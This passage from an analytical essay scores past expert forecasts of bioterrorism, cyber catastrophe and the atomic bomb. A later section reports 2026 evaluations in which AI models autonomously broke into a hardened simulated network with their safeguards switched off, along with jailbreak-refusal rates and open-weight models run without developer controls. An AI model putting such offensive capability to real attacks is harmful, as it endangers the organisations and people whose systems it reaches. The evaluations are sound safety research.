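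The survey's nuclear forecasts are more damaging to the panel's record. Lugar asked how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and the median answers were four within ten years and six within twenty. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, and it was still the only new nuclear state when the twenty years ended in early 2025. Of the 63 experts who answered the twenty-year question, only three had said fewer than two. Nearly everyone overestimated, so the panel can't defend these forecasts by saying it gave only a modest probability.

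The choice of experts probably contributed to this. Lugar invited people whose opinions he valued and left out serving officials. Almost four-fifths of them thought their own country spent too little on nonproliferation, and nobody thought it spent too much. People who consider a danger trivial rarely specialise in it. Booker and colleagues also noticed that unusually many answers fell between 50% and 59%, and suspected that many experts had written 50%. Some of those experts may have meant "I don't know", which would raise the average without reflecting any particular fear.

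Lugar stated that the survey was not a scientific poll, but few of the people who used it passed this on. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey and classed 105 as uncritical, including 15 that voiced some doubt about its methods but used the numbers anyway. Only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. One of the survey's organisers told Booker and colleagues that his team had put the percentages first in the write-up because it knew reporters would want them.

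### "More likely than not"

In December 2008 a commission set up by Congress, chaired by former senator Bob Graham with former senator Jim Talent as his deputy, made a bolder forecast. "Unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction "somewhere in the world by the end of 2013". The Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated its forecast in these words a year later, adding that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear.

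The forecast gives a date, a type of actor and a probability above one half, so it is much easier to score than most warnings, but it sets no minimum number of casualties. In his testimony, *Statement of Senator Bob Graham*, Graham used "weapon of mass destruction" to cover nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. In April 2013 somebody posted letters containing a toxin to President Obama and a senator, and nobody was hurt. The Biological Weapons Convention covers toxins, so a defender could argue that the forecast came true on a literal reading. But readers were expecting an attack that caused mass destruction, and none had happened by the end of 2013.

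The word "unless" is also a weak defence of the forecast, because the commission did not think the world had acted with great urgency. In January 2010 it gave the American government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. It would be odd to credit the warning with preventive measures that the commission itself said were missing.

The forecast was overblown, but a single miss at slightly more than even odds is weak evidence about the commission's general judgement. Some critics objected at the time. The commission called its assessment unanimous, but the Arms Control Association reported that commission member Henry Sokolski criticised the prediction after the world's media picked it up. In February 2010, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Threats* argued that the commission had exaggerated the danger.

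The wording also became stronger as people repeated it. In a press release from Harvard's Belfer Center, Graham said that an attack was "likely". The paper *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (Suk, Zmorzynska and colleagues, 2011) later summarised the commission's view as "very likely". A reader could take "more likely than not" to mean 51% and "very likely" to mean 90%, yet nobody had produced new evidence in between.

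Milton Leitenberg, a historian of biological weapons programmes, raised the best-informed objection before the commission met. Tara O'Toole, who headed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh, had called bioterrorism one of the most pressing problems on the planet. Leitenberg replied "No. Absolutely not", according to a summary by the Carnegie Endowment (2006). He complained that well-known crisis exercises had given imaginary terrorists abilities that neither superpower's programme had achieved. The Soviet government hid evidence from the scientists who misjudged Sverdlovsk, but those who forecast bioterrorism in 2005 and 2008 could read the history of past programmes, and Leitenberg had pointed them to it.

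### Terrorists are not earthquakes

Splitting an attack into steps might produce better forecasts than asking a one-line question. The Department of Homeland Security tried this in its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006. Dozens of experts estimated the probability of each step, such as choosing a target or acquiring a germ, and computer models estimated the casualties. The department then ranked 28 biological agents by risk and hoped to use the ranking to guide spending on defences.

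The Department of Homeland Security also asked the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, to review the method. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) listed mathematical and statistical mistakes that had "corrupted results" and models far more detailed than the available data could support. Five committee members summarised the findings in a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), and wrote that the detail created an illusion of precision. The committee unanimously advised against basing later assessments on this one.

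The committee's most important objection was that the department had treated terrorists like earthquakes, which do not move when a city strengthens its buildings. Suppose experts think an attacker has a 70% chance of choosing target A and a 30% chance of choosing target B. If the government makes A impossible to attack, a model with fixed probabilities shows the risk falling by 70%. But an attacker who notices the defences will choose B instead, so the risk may hardly fall. The committee wanted models that calculated which attack would best serve the terrorists' aims, given the defences they could see.

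Parnell and colleagues also argued that multiplying many small probabilities makes every attack look negligible, and that the method would have dismissed the September 11 attacks. This is less convincing, because a sound calculation adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of target and weapon, and the total can be large even if each combination is improbable.

The committee did not think the risk of bioterrorism was exaggerated, although its critique is sometimes useful to people who do. It wrote in its report that bioengineering was "now available to small terrorist groups and even to deranged individuals", which is a strong judgement about feasibility. The members' affiliations, which the National Academies printed at the front of the report, suggest that most were chosen for their skill in statistics and risk analysis, and a few for their expertise in medicine and disease. They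 were better placed to find errors in the department's mathematics than to judge what a deranged individual could do in a laboratory.

The department also had some influence on the text. It received a draft in January 2008 for a security review, after which the committee changed a few statements that it thought readers might misinterpret. The Department of Homeland Security (2008) wrote a technical reply to the draft.

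### Fifty-nine experts

Seven years later the question came up again, because the American government wanted to know whether certain biological research carried security risks. That depends partly on how likely anyone is to use a biological weapon. In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) surveyed 59 experts from a range of fields using the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the others' answers, and can then revise their own. Answering separately spares them the pressure of arguing with an eminent colleague in person.

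The experts estimated the probability of a large-scale biological attack within ten years. Their answers ranged from 1% to 100%, with an average of 57.5%. The period ended in 2025 without such an attack, so the average has a Brier score of 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecast of 50% would have received.

The average was also much higher than the 32.6% in Lugar's survey, after ten years without such an attack. The two studies used different experts and different wording, so this does not prove that specialists had grown more afraid, but little in the historical record justified greater fear. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, many of them hoaxes or threats. The only deaths were the five caused by the anthrax letters of 2001.

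The spread of the forecasts may matter more than the average of 57.5%. One panelist thought an attack almost impossible and another thought it certain, so at least one of them was badly mistaken about how hard such an attack would be or how many people wanted to carry one out. An official who hears only the average may think the experts roughly agree that the odds are slightly better than even.

### Skill and organisation

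The forecasters had one well-documented case of a large group that tried to use biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese sect with thousands of members, including trained scientists, worked on them for several years in the early 1990s. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe its aim as human extinction. As far as anyone knows, its biological attacks killed nobody. Its chemical weapons did kill people, most notoriously in March 1995, when members released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground and 13 people died.

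Aum was rich and determined, and its failure suggests that biological terrorism is hard. But the Japanese police and American intelligence seem to have known nothing of its biological work while it was going on, so they might have missed a more competent group too.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the weapons proliferation scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley used Aum and several state programmes to explain why such efforts disappoint their sponsors. Drawing on interviews with former weapons scientists, she argued that the scarce resource was experienced people who could work together. Much of their knowledge was tacit, built up over years in a team. Political interference made the shortage worse, as did secrecy, which kept colleagues from learning from each other. A review on Eukaryote Writes Blog summarised the book's message as "we’re not all living on borrowed time".

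Kathleen Vogel, who studies how intelligence agencies use science, argued in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) that American analysts followed the spread of equipment and published research but paid too little attention to whether a given group could use them. Counting laboratories and papers makes the threat appear to grow every year, because the number of both keeps rising. The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* makes the same complaint about "narrow, abstract technical details", and adds that the analysts had only occasional contact with scientific advisers.

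Jefferson et al. (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, reported on a workshop where participants cited the failures of former weapons programmes as evidence that tacit knowledge was a real barrier. A 2014 journal article with the same main title noted that policymakers had called bioterrorism imminent with little analysis of who the attackers might be, citing the commission's forecast among its examples.

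This is a better objection to the forecasts than the absence of attacks, since anyone could have made it in 2005. But it rests on few cases. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's table of state programmes lists eleven countries. The evidence on terrorists is thinner still, because only Aum and al-Qaeda are widely thought to have made a serious effort, and both failed. Two failures cannot rule out even a high rate of success, since two groups that each had a 78% chance of success would both fail about one time in twenty (0.22²).

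The cases may also be unrepresentative. Historians can study only the programmes that came to light, and without a few defectors they would know far less about the largest, the Soviet one. The American government has said publicly since 2021 that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, but outsiders cannot judge how well those are run. The Soviet example also limits how far the argument applies to states, because Biopreparat suffered from secrecy and bureaucracy as much as any organisation, and the Soviet Union still had enough money, people and time to build its weapons.

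The cases are also old. Every programme in the table had ended by 1994, and biologists have since automated or simplified work that once took years of practice. Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought that terrorists had so far been unable to cause a catastrophe with biological weapons, but that this could change as biotechnology became more accessible and more people learned to use it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument implies that new tools help an unskilled group less than the tools' inventors expect. It does not include an estimate of how much less, and we cannot derive one from interviews with people who worked in the 1970s and 1980s, especially for a group that can ask an AI for advice.

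## Predictions of a cyber catastrophe

The shortage of skilled people that held back biological weapons should matter less for cyberattacks, because a hacker needs no laboratory and others can copy a working program for free. Experts have warned since at least 1991 that hackers could kill many people or shut down a country's essential services for weeks. Nobody had carried out an attack on that scale by December 2026, but hackers had caused billions of dollars in damage, and AI models had begun to break into well-defended test networks without human help.

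### "Electronic Pearl Harbor"

In June 1991 the security consultant Winn Schwartau told a congressional committee that America's poorly protected computers were "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". The comparison with Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in 1941 implies a single, sudden blow by a foreign enemy. *Computers at Risk* (1991), a National Research Council report, warned that a future terrorist "may" do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb", but gave no date. It also raised concerns about bad design and accidents, which require no enemy.

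President Clinton later appointed a commission to study the risk to power, telecommunications, banking and other essential systems. In 1997 it reported no evidence of an impending cyberattack that could cripple them, but said the ability to do harm was widespread and growing fast. Its chairman, Robert Marsh, sounded more alarmed in public. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted his warning that an adversary could reach "the heart of our infrastructures from anywhere instantaneously". The magazine added that perhaps 20 million people had the means and skill to do "some level of damage", a phrase that could cover anything from defacing a website to blacking out a city.

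In July 2002 the US Naval War College and the research firm Gartner ran a game called Digital Pearl Harbor, in which specialists planned attacks on the power grid, telephone networks, the internet and banks. They concluded that crippling the country would take about $200 million, five years of preparation and intelligence that usually only a state can gather. These estimates are rough because they came from a discussion, but they give some indication of who could carry out such an attack, which the warnings of 1991 did not.

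Peter Sommer and Ian Brown were also fairly calm in their 2011 study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They thought very few single cyber events could cause a global shock. Their exceptions were a successful attack on one of the internet's basic protocols and a solar flare that destroyed communications equipment. They worried more about several failures at once, such as a cyberattack during a natural disaster. They advised governments to plan for recovery.

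Leon Panetta, the American defence secretary, was much less restrained. In October 2012 he told business executives in New York that enemies could derail trains, contaminate water supplies and shut down the power grid, and that the combined result "could be a cyber Pearl Harbor". He gave no date or probability. Like the British Medical Association, he used a frightening possibility to argue for a policy. A cybersecurity bill had failed in the Senate two months earlier, and he pressed for new legislation in the speech.

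The Defense Science Board is a committee of outside experts who advise the Pentagon. In January 2013 it concluded that the United States could not be confident its essential military computer systems would work if a sophisticated, well-funded enemy attacked them while also using its other military and intelligence capabilities. The board compared the possible consequences, in some ways, to the nuclear threat of the Cold War. It was assessing what a great power could do in a war and did not forecast such an attack.

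Two months later James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate there was only a "remote chance" that a major cyberattack on American infrastructure would cause long-term, widespread disruption within two years. He argued that most actors lacked the skill, and that Russia and China were unlikely to attempt such an attack outside a military conflict or crisis. This was the most precise judgement of the period, because it specified an outcome and a deadline and assessed ability separately from intent. No such disruption occurred in those two years.

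### Two surveys with deadlines

In 2004, the Pew Research Center and Elon University surveyed internet experts, and 66% agreed that at least one devastating attack would hit the networked information infrastructure or the US power grid within ten years. Pew's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014) lists what had happened by the end of that period, including attacks on Georgian government websites, a breach of data on 76 million households at JPMorgan Chase, and Stuxnet, a program aimed at the centrifuges of an Iranian nuclear plant. The forecast was overblown, since even Stuxnet, which came closest to being a weapon, damaged only one plant.

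In 2014 the organisers asked a better question, which was whether a major cyberattack would, by 2025, have caused "widespread harm" to a country's security and its ability to protect its population. They defined widespread harm as significant loss of life or losses of tens of billions of dollars. Of 1,642 respondents, 61% said yes. The Independent reported the result under the headline *The world is due 'a major cyber attack causing widespread harm'*, which made the attack sound overdue.

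The 61% is the share of respondents who answered yes, not the probability of an attack. A respondent who thought the attack 51% likely counted as a yes, and so did one who was certain of it. If every yes had meant 51% and every no 49%, the average forecast would have been about 50%. At least one yes is hard to explain. Dave Kissoondoyal, who heads a company, answered yes but wrote that he "would not say" a major attack would have caused widespread harm, only that "the risks will be there".

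Many respondents were probably not security specialists either. According to Pew Research Center (2014), the organisers sent invitations to mailing lists for internet researchers, political scientists and sociologists, and to people who followed Pew's work on the internet. Answering was voluntary, so people interested in the danger may have been more likely to respond.

NotPetya came closest to fulfilling the forecast. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released this program in Ukraine, where it wiped computers and spread to companies around the world. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion, including hundreds of millions each for the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. "Tens of billions" normally means at least $20 billion, so the estimate is about half of what the forecast required. The estimate is rough, and a defender of the forecast could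 argue that the true cost was high enough. But NotPetya did not stop Ukraine from defending itself, and it caused no significant loss of life. This forecast was overblown too, because only the financial damage came close to what it predicted.

### What the attacks cost

Ukraine has suffered several of the attacks that forecasters had in mind, including two on its power grid. The published effects of these and some other well-known attacks are as follows:

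| Attack | Published effect |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | More than $10 billion worldwide |
| Kyivstar, a Ukrainian phone company, December 2023 | About 24 million mobile customers cut off, some for days; about $95 million in lost revenue |
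| Change Healthcare, an American payments firm, February 2024 | About $3 billion for its parent company |
| Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, 2025 | About £1.9 billion for the British economy |

The two blackouts proved that hackers can cut power to a real city, which some sceptics had doubted. They also showed how quickly engineers can restore it. In 2015 the operators drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand.

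Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the best test so far of what a capable state would do with cyberattacks in a war. Russian hackers knocked out thousands of satellite modems on the first day and wiped computers across the Ukrainian government. Missiles did far more harm to the power supply. In November 2022 Ukraine's prime minister said that strikes had disabled nearly half of the energy system. Russia relied mainly on explosives despite its skill with cyberattacks and its strong reasons to use them. But Ukraine had been practising its defences since 2015 and had help from Western technology companies, so a less prepared country might have suffered more.

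### Why the catastrophe didn't come

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued as early as 2002 that forecasters were confusing the vulnerability of computers with the vulnerability of the services that use them. Power companies and waterworks routinely deal with storms, burst pipes and broken equipment. The United States also has tens of thousands of separate water systems, so an attacker would have to break into many of them to cause a national emergency.

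In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011), Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, examined past blackouts, natural disasters and bombings of cities. He found that people mostly helped each other and that services recovered sooner than planners had feared. Doom scenarios often assume instead that people will panic and society will collapse.

In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), Thomas Rid defined an act of war as violent, political and a means to an end, and argued that no cyberattack had met all three conditions. He classed the known attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion. His definition is useful against loose talk of war, but it is little help in estimating how much damage to expect, because sabotage could also be catastrophic.

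Other scholars looked at what an attacker would gain. Erik Gartzke (2013) pointed out that the effects of a cyberattack are usually temporary. Unless an army follows, the victim recovers and may retaliate. Lennart Maschmeyer (2021) studied Russian operations in Ukraine and argued that hackers must trade off speed, intensity and control. The attacks on Ukraine's power grid took many months to prepare and had small effects. NotPetya did far more damage, but its makers lost control of it and it spread to Russian companies.

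A common reply is that the ordinary attacks were serious enough. The White House's economic advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. That is well over the threshold in the 2014 survey, but the losses came from a great many incidents. One respondent, the computer scientist Jeremy Epstein, had predicted almost exactly this, telling Pew that damage to manufacturers and utilities would reach billions, but that because it "ramps up slowly, it will be accepted as just another cost". A London hospital trust also found that a 2024 cyberattack on its blood-testing provider was a contributing factor in a patient's death.

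If these losses were the real problem, talk of Pearl Harbor may have drawn attention away from them. Clapper seems to have thought so, since in 2015 he told Congress to expect a continuing series of low-to-moderate attacks rather than a "Cyber Armageddon". Lawson and Michael Middleton (2019), who traced the Pearl Harbor comparison over 25 years, reported a widespread view that it had left Americans watching for the wrong threat when Russian hackers stole and leaked emails during the 2016 election. This is plausible but hard to prove, since we do not know what officials would have done without the comparison.

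The forecasters' warnings can't be the main reason that catastrophe was avoided, because many countries that spent much less on defence escaped it too. The forecasters could still claim that their warnings led to better defences, such as the mandatory security standards that American power companies have had to meet since the late 2000s.

### A better hacker

Part of the sceptics' case was that serious attacks take rare skills and a lot of time. AI put this in doubt in 2026. In April the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly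 the AI Safety Institute) called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

The reaction followed a familiar pattern of alarm, then doubts a few weeks later. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported those doubts, but it also quoted one person who said that the model needed less detailed instructions than its predecessors, which lowers the barrier to entry.

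*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguished finding flaws in software from exploiting flaws already found. The argument had treated these as one ability. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval ran from three to thirteen months, so the jump was real but its size was uncertain.

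The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding, and there was no comparison group. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch concluded that Mythos was not just hype, but that its advantage in finding flaws lay mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

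OpenAI went further in September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy. The policy sets thresholds for cyberattacks as well as biology, and OpenAI has promised extra safeguards for models that reach them. A model is "Critical" for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its conclusion partly on the model's having found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Two days later, on the model's release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that it was the company's first at that level.

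*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, was more cautious. It concluded that offensive use of the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The disagreement may be partly about words, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning and the two companies tested different targets.

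### Zero Energy

AISI then tested the question on Zero Energy, a cyber range it had built for the purpose. A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or AI models can practise attacks. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy simulated a company doing sensitive research, with much stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed its design. The whole project took five months.

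AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median time and cost of a success were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

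The newer model's twelve successes out of twelve are hard to explain by luck. If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed all twelve times only about one time in twenty. GPT-6 Astra's record is slightly less certain because it leaves out runs that did not finish.

AISI itself had been complacent. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The institute said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models, and the NCSC responded with a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

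Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding to them. One standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Some of this may have made the task harder, since real companies tend to have forgotten old machines and careless employees. AISI also thought a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

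The absence of defenders is probably the most important limitation. A competent defender would have a good chance of noticing an intruder who spent fifteen hours experimenting on a network. Companies differ enormously in how closely they watch their networks, so the result is more worrying for a small firm than for a large bank.

Zero Energy was also not an uplift study, since AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker and had no comparison group working without AI. So we don't know what a skilled team would have achieved on the same network, or how far an amateur would get with the models' help. But if a model can do the whole job alone, the user's skill matters much less, so it is reasonable to guess that amateurs would gain a lot.

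### Does this change the verdict?

The old forecasts remain overblown, because their deadlines of 2014 and 2025 had passed before an AI model released in 2026 could affect them. It matters more whether the sceptics' explanation still holds. The players in 2002 thought a national catastrophe would take $200 million and five years, and a model has now taken control of one protected network for $168. These are the costs of very different achievements, so their ratio isn't meaningful. Still, expert work that used to take a team may now cost very little, which weakens both Clapper's argument that most actors lack the skill and Maschmeyer's argument that intense attacks have to be slow.

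The rest of the sceptics' case still holds. Control of one office network does not cut off a city's water. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would have to disrupt physical services at many organisations at about the same time, and badly enough that staff could not restore them for weeks. Zero Energy did not test any of that. The attacker would also have to want a catastrophe, and the governments most able to cause one still have to fear retaliation. Finding unknown flaws in widely used software may be more relevant to catastrophe than success on a single range, because one such flaw can expose thousands of organisations at once. Software makers can use the same discoveries to repair the flaws, so much depends on whether they do so before attackers exploit them.

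Safeguards should slow misuse for a while. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to bypass its restrictions on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But people can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's controls. In 2025 these models were six to ten months behind the best ones on cyber tasks. AISI later found that the gap had narrowed, but warned that this finding could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview.

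Evidence from real attacks was mixed in late 2026. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing repairs at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. None of the weaknesses involved were new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers seem to have been using AI to do familiar things faster and more cheaply, which fits the history of frequent, costly attacks better than it fits predictions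 of a cyber Pearl Harbor.

The NCSC has also made a new forecast, in the headline of *Cyber chief* (2026), that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, which means by late 2028. This will almost certainly come true, because even a failed attack would count and criminals already use AI against many kinds of organisation. A forecast that an AI-assisted attack will leave a million people in Britain without power for a day by the end of 2028 would be much more likely to prove wrong, but far more useful to anyone deciding how much to spend on the grid.

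## The atomic bomb: hesitant committees and a test at Livermore

The catastrophe that the cyber forecasters were judging has not happened, but the atomic bomb was built. Physicists announced in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split and release energy, and the United States tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945. Several committees gave their opinions in between, so we can check them against a known date. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory tried a different method, asking a few young physicists to design a bomb from published sources and then judging the design.

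### A committee with $6,000

In 1939 most physicists thought a bomb was impossible or at least impractical. Henry Tizard, who advised the British government on air defence, put the odds at 100,000 to 1 against. That forecast has a Brier score of almost 1, the worst possible, but Tizard sensibly let the research continue, because it was cheap and the danger would be enormous if he was wrong.

In the United States the early pressure came mostly from foreign-born physicists, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's 1945 official history. Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner enlisted Albert Einstein, and a letter from Einstein helped persuade President Roosevelt to appoint an Advisory Committee on Uranium. Its members were Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, and an ordnance officer each from the army and the navy. They first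 met on 21 October 1939 and told Roosevelt eleven days later that atomic power and an atomic bomb were both possible.

The army and navy then provided $6,000 for materials. When the committee met again in April 1940, its members had heard that a large part of a Berlin research institute was working on uranium. They still made no definite recommendation, apparently because they were waiting for a measurement from Columbia University. In June the committee came under Vannevar Bush, head of a new government organisation for military research. By November 1941 Bush's organisation had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million.

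The Uranium Committee never predicted when a bomb would be built, so nobody can score its judgement. Its small budget suggests the members thought a bomb was unlikely, or at least unlikely to matter in the war.

### From tons to kilograms

Much of the early doubt was about weight. In 1939 physicists estimated that a bomb would need tons of uranium, too much for any aircraft to carry. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, redid the calculation for uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, and found that about a kilogram might be enough. Their figure was too low, but an aircraft could carry many times that weight, so their conclusion still held. The main uncertainty was now whether a government could produce enough uranium-235.

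Britain set up the MAUD Committee to check the claim. Its chairman, George Thomson of Imperial College London, had decided only two months earlier that uranium was not worth pursuing. The other original members were the physicists James Chadwick, John Cockcroft, Mark Oliphant and Philip Moon. Patrick Blackett and others joined later. Frisch and Peierls could not sit on the committee because they were foreign, but they joined a technical subcommittee that September.

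The committee first met on 10 April 1940 and spent fifteen months on the question. Teams at four universities did experiments and calculations, and the chemical company ICI advised on production. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war, and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. Only Blackett thought the date was too optimistic.

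### Three American reviews

Briggs meanwhile wanted an impartial opinion of his own programme. The National Academy of Sciences appointed a review committee at Bush's request, under Arthur Compton, a physicist at the University of Chicago. The other active members were William Coolidge, Ernest Lawrence, John Slater and John Van Vleck. The committee met on 30 April and 5 May 1941 and submitted a unanimous report on 17 May.

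Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* (1941) recommended six months of much more intense work. It discussed three military uses: scattering radioactive material over enemy territory, powering ships, and bombs. The reviewers expected the first of these no earlier than 1943 and wrote that bombs "can hardly be anticipated before 1945". They knew that some British experts expected faster results. They asked for a physicist to be flown over from Cambridge to share what he knew, but he was an expert on controlled reactions, not bombs.

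According to *The Manhattan Project*, a later government history, Bush was disappointed because he wanted evidence that the research would be useful if America soon went to war. He had engineers added to the committee and asked for a second report. It arrived on 11 July, supported the first, and gave no assurance of immediate applications.

The third report, dated 6 November, was much more positive. The committee opened by raising the possibility that explosive fission would become the predominant factor in military action "within a few years" (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). It now thought a powerful bomb feasible, although its highest estimate of the material needed was fifty times its lowest. It expected a significant number of bombs in three or four years if all possible effort was made.

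### How the British verdict reached Washington

The British had sent Briggs their minutes and reports. When Oliphant flew to the United States in late August 1941, officially to discuss radar, he was amazed to learn that Briggs had put these papers in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant told the committee that it had no right to work on anything but the bomb. He then went to see Lawrence, who contacted Compton and James Conant, a chemist who worked closely with Bush. Conant had been a sceptic. In September 1941 he admitted having argued that the project should "be put in wraps for the duration of the war", but said that if anyone was going to make such a weapon, America had to do it first (quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward*, 2014).

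The British findings also reached American officials through channels other than Oliphant's visit. Bush and Conant had informally seen a draft of the British report that summer, and Thomson gave Conant the official version on 3 October. Six days later Bush summarised the findings for Roosevelt, who told him to move as fast as possible on research but not to start production. Compton's third review was still unfinished, so it supported a decision that Roosevelt had already partly made. Bush forwarded the review on 27 November, and *The Manhattan Project* records that Roosevelt returned it in January 1942 with a handwritten "OK".

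The British and Academy reports were independent only in a narrow sense. The Smyth Report calls them independent evaluations because the Academy's committee never received the British report. But Bush and Conant asked for the third review partly because they had learned that the British were optimistic, and Lawrence, who had heard the case from Oliphant in person, sat on the committee. New American measurements also contributed to the change of mind. The agreement between the two countries is therefore some evidence that the judgement was sound, but weaker evidence than if the two groups had had no contact.

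### Who was right in 1941?

| Report | Judgement on a bomb | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium Committee, November 1939 | Possible | None |
| First Academy review, May 1941 | Possible and enormously destructive | Hardly before 1945 |
| Second Academy review, July 1941 | No immediate applications promised | None |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | Practicable and probably decisive | Material ready by end of 1943 |
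| Third Academy review, November 1941 | Feasible | Three or four years with all possible effort |

The MAUD Committee was right that a bomb was feasible, but its date was about a year and a half too early. The hesitant Americans did better on timing. Their first review's estimate of "hardly before 1945" was correct, but it was only a lower limit and would have been just as correct if the bomb had arrived in 1960. The same review made a riskier prediction when it gave better than even odds of a controlled chain reaction, perhaps within 18 months. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved one on 2 December 1942, about two weeks after the 18 months ended. The third review did best, since its estimate of three or four years from November 1941 meant late 1944 to late 1945, a range that included the actual date.

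The third review was much less accurate about cost. It estimated that separating enough of the rare uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million, but the separation plants eventually cost about $1 billion.

These judgements also affected the outcome, since the optimistic British one helped to produce the weapon. If Washington had followed Conant's original advice and shelved the project, the United States would not have had a bomb in 1945, and historians might now regard the MAUD Committee as enthusiasts. The committee predicted the wrong date, but it had identified a specific quantity that determined whether a bomb was practical, and other scientists could check that quantity.

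### The Nth country

After 1945 the bomb was no longer speculative, and governments began to ask who else could build one. Analysts called this the "Nth country problem". In March 1963 President Kennedy spoke of a possible world in the 1970s with 15 or 20 nuclear powers, as Burr (2003) recalls in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*. At the end of the 1970s there were about seven. Kennedy had named only a possibility, and whether the fear behind it was justified depended on how hard it was to design a bomb without access to secrets.

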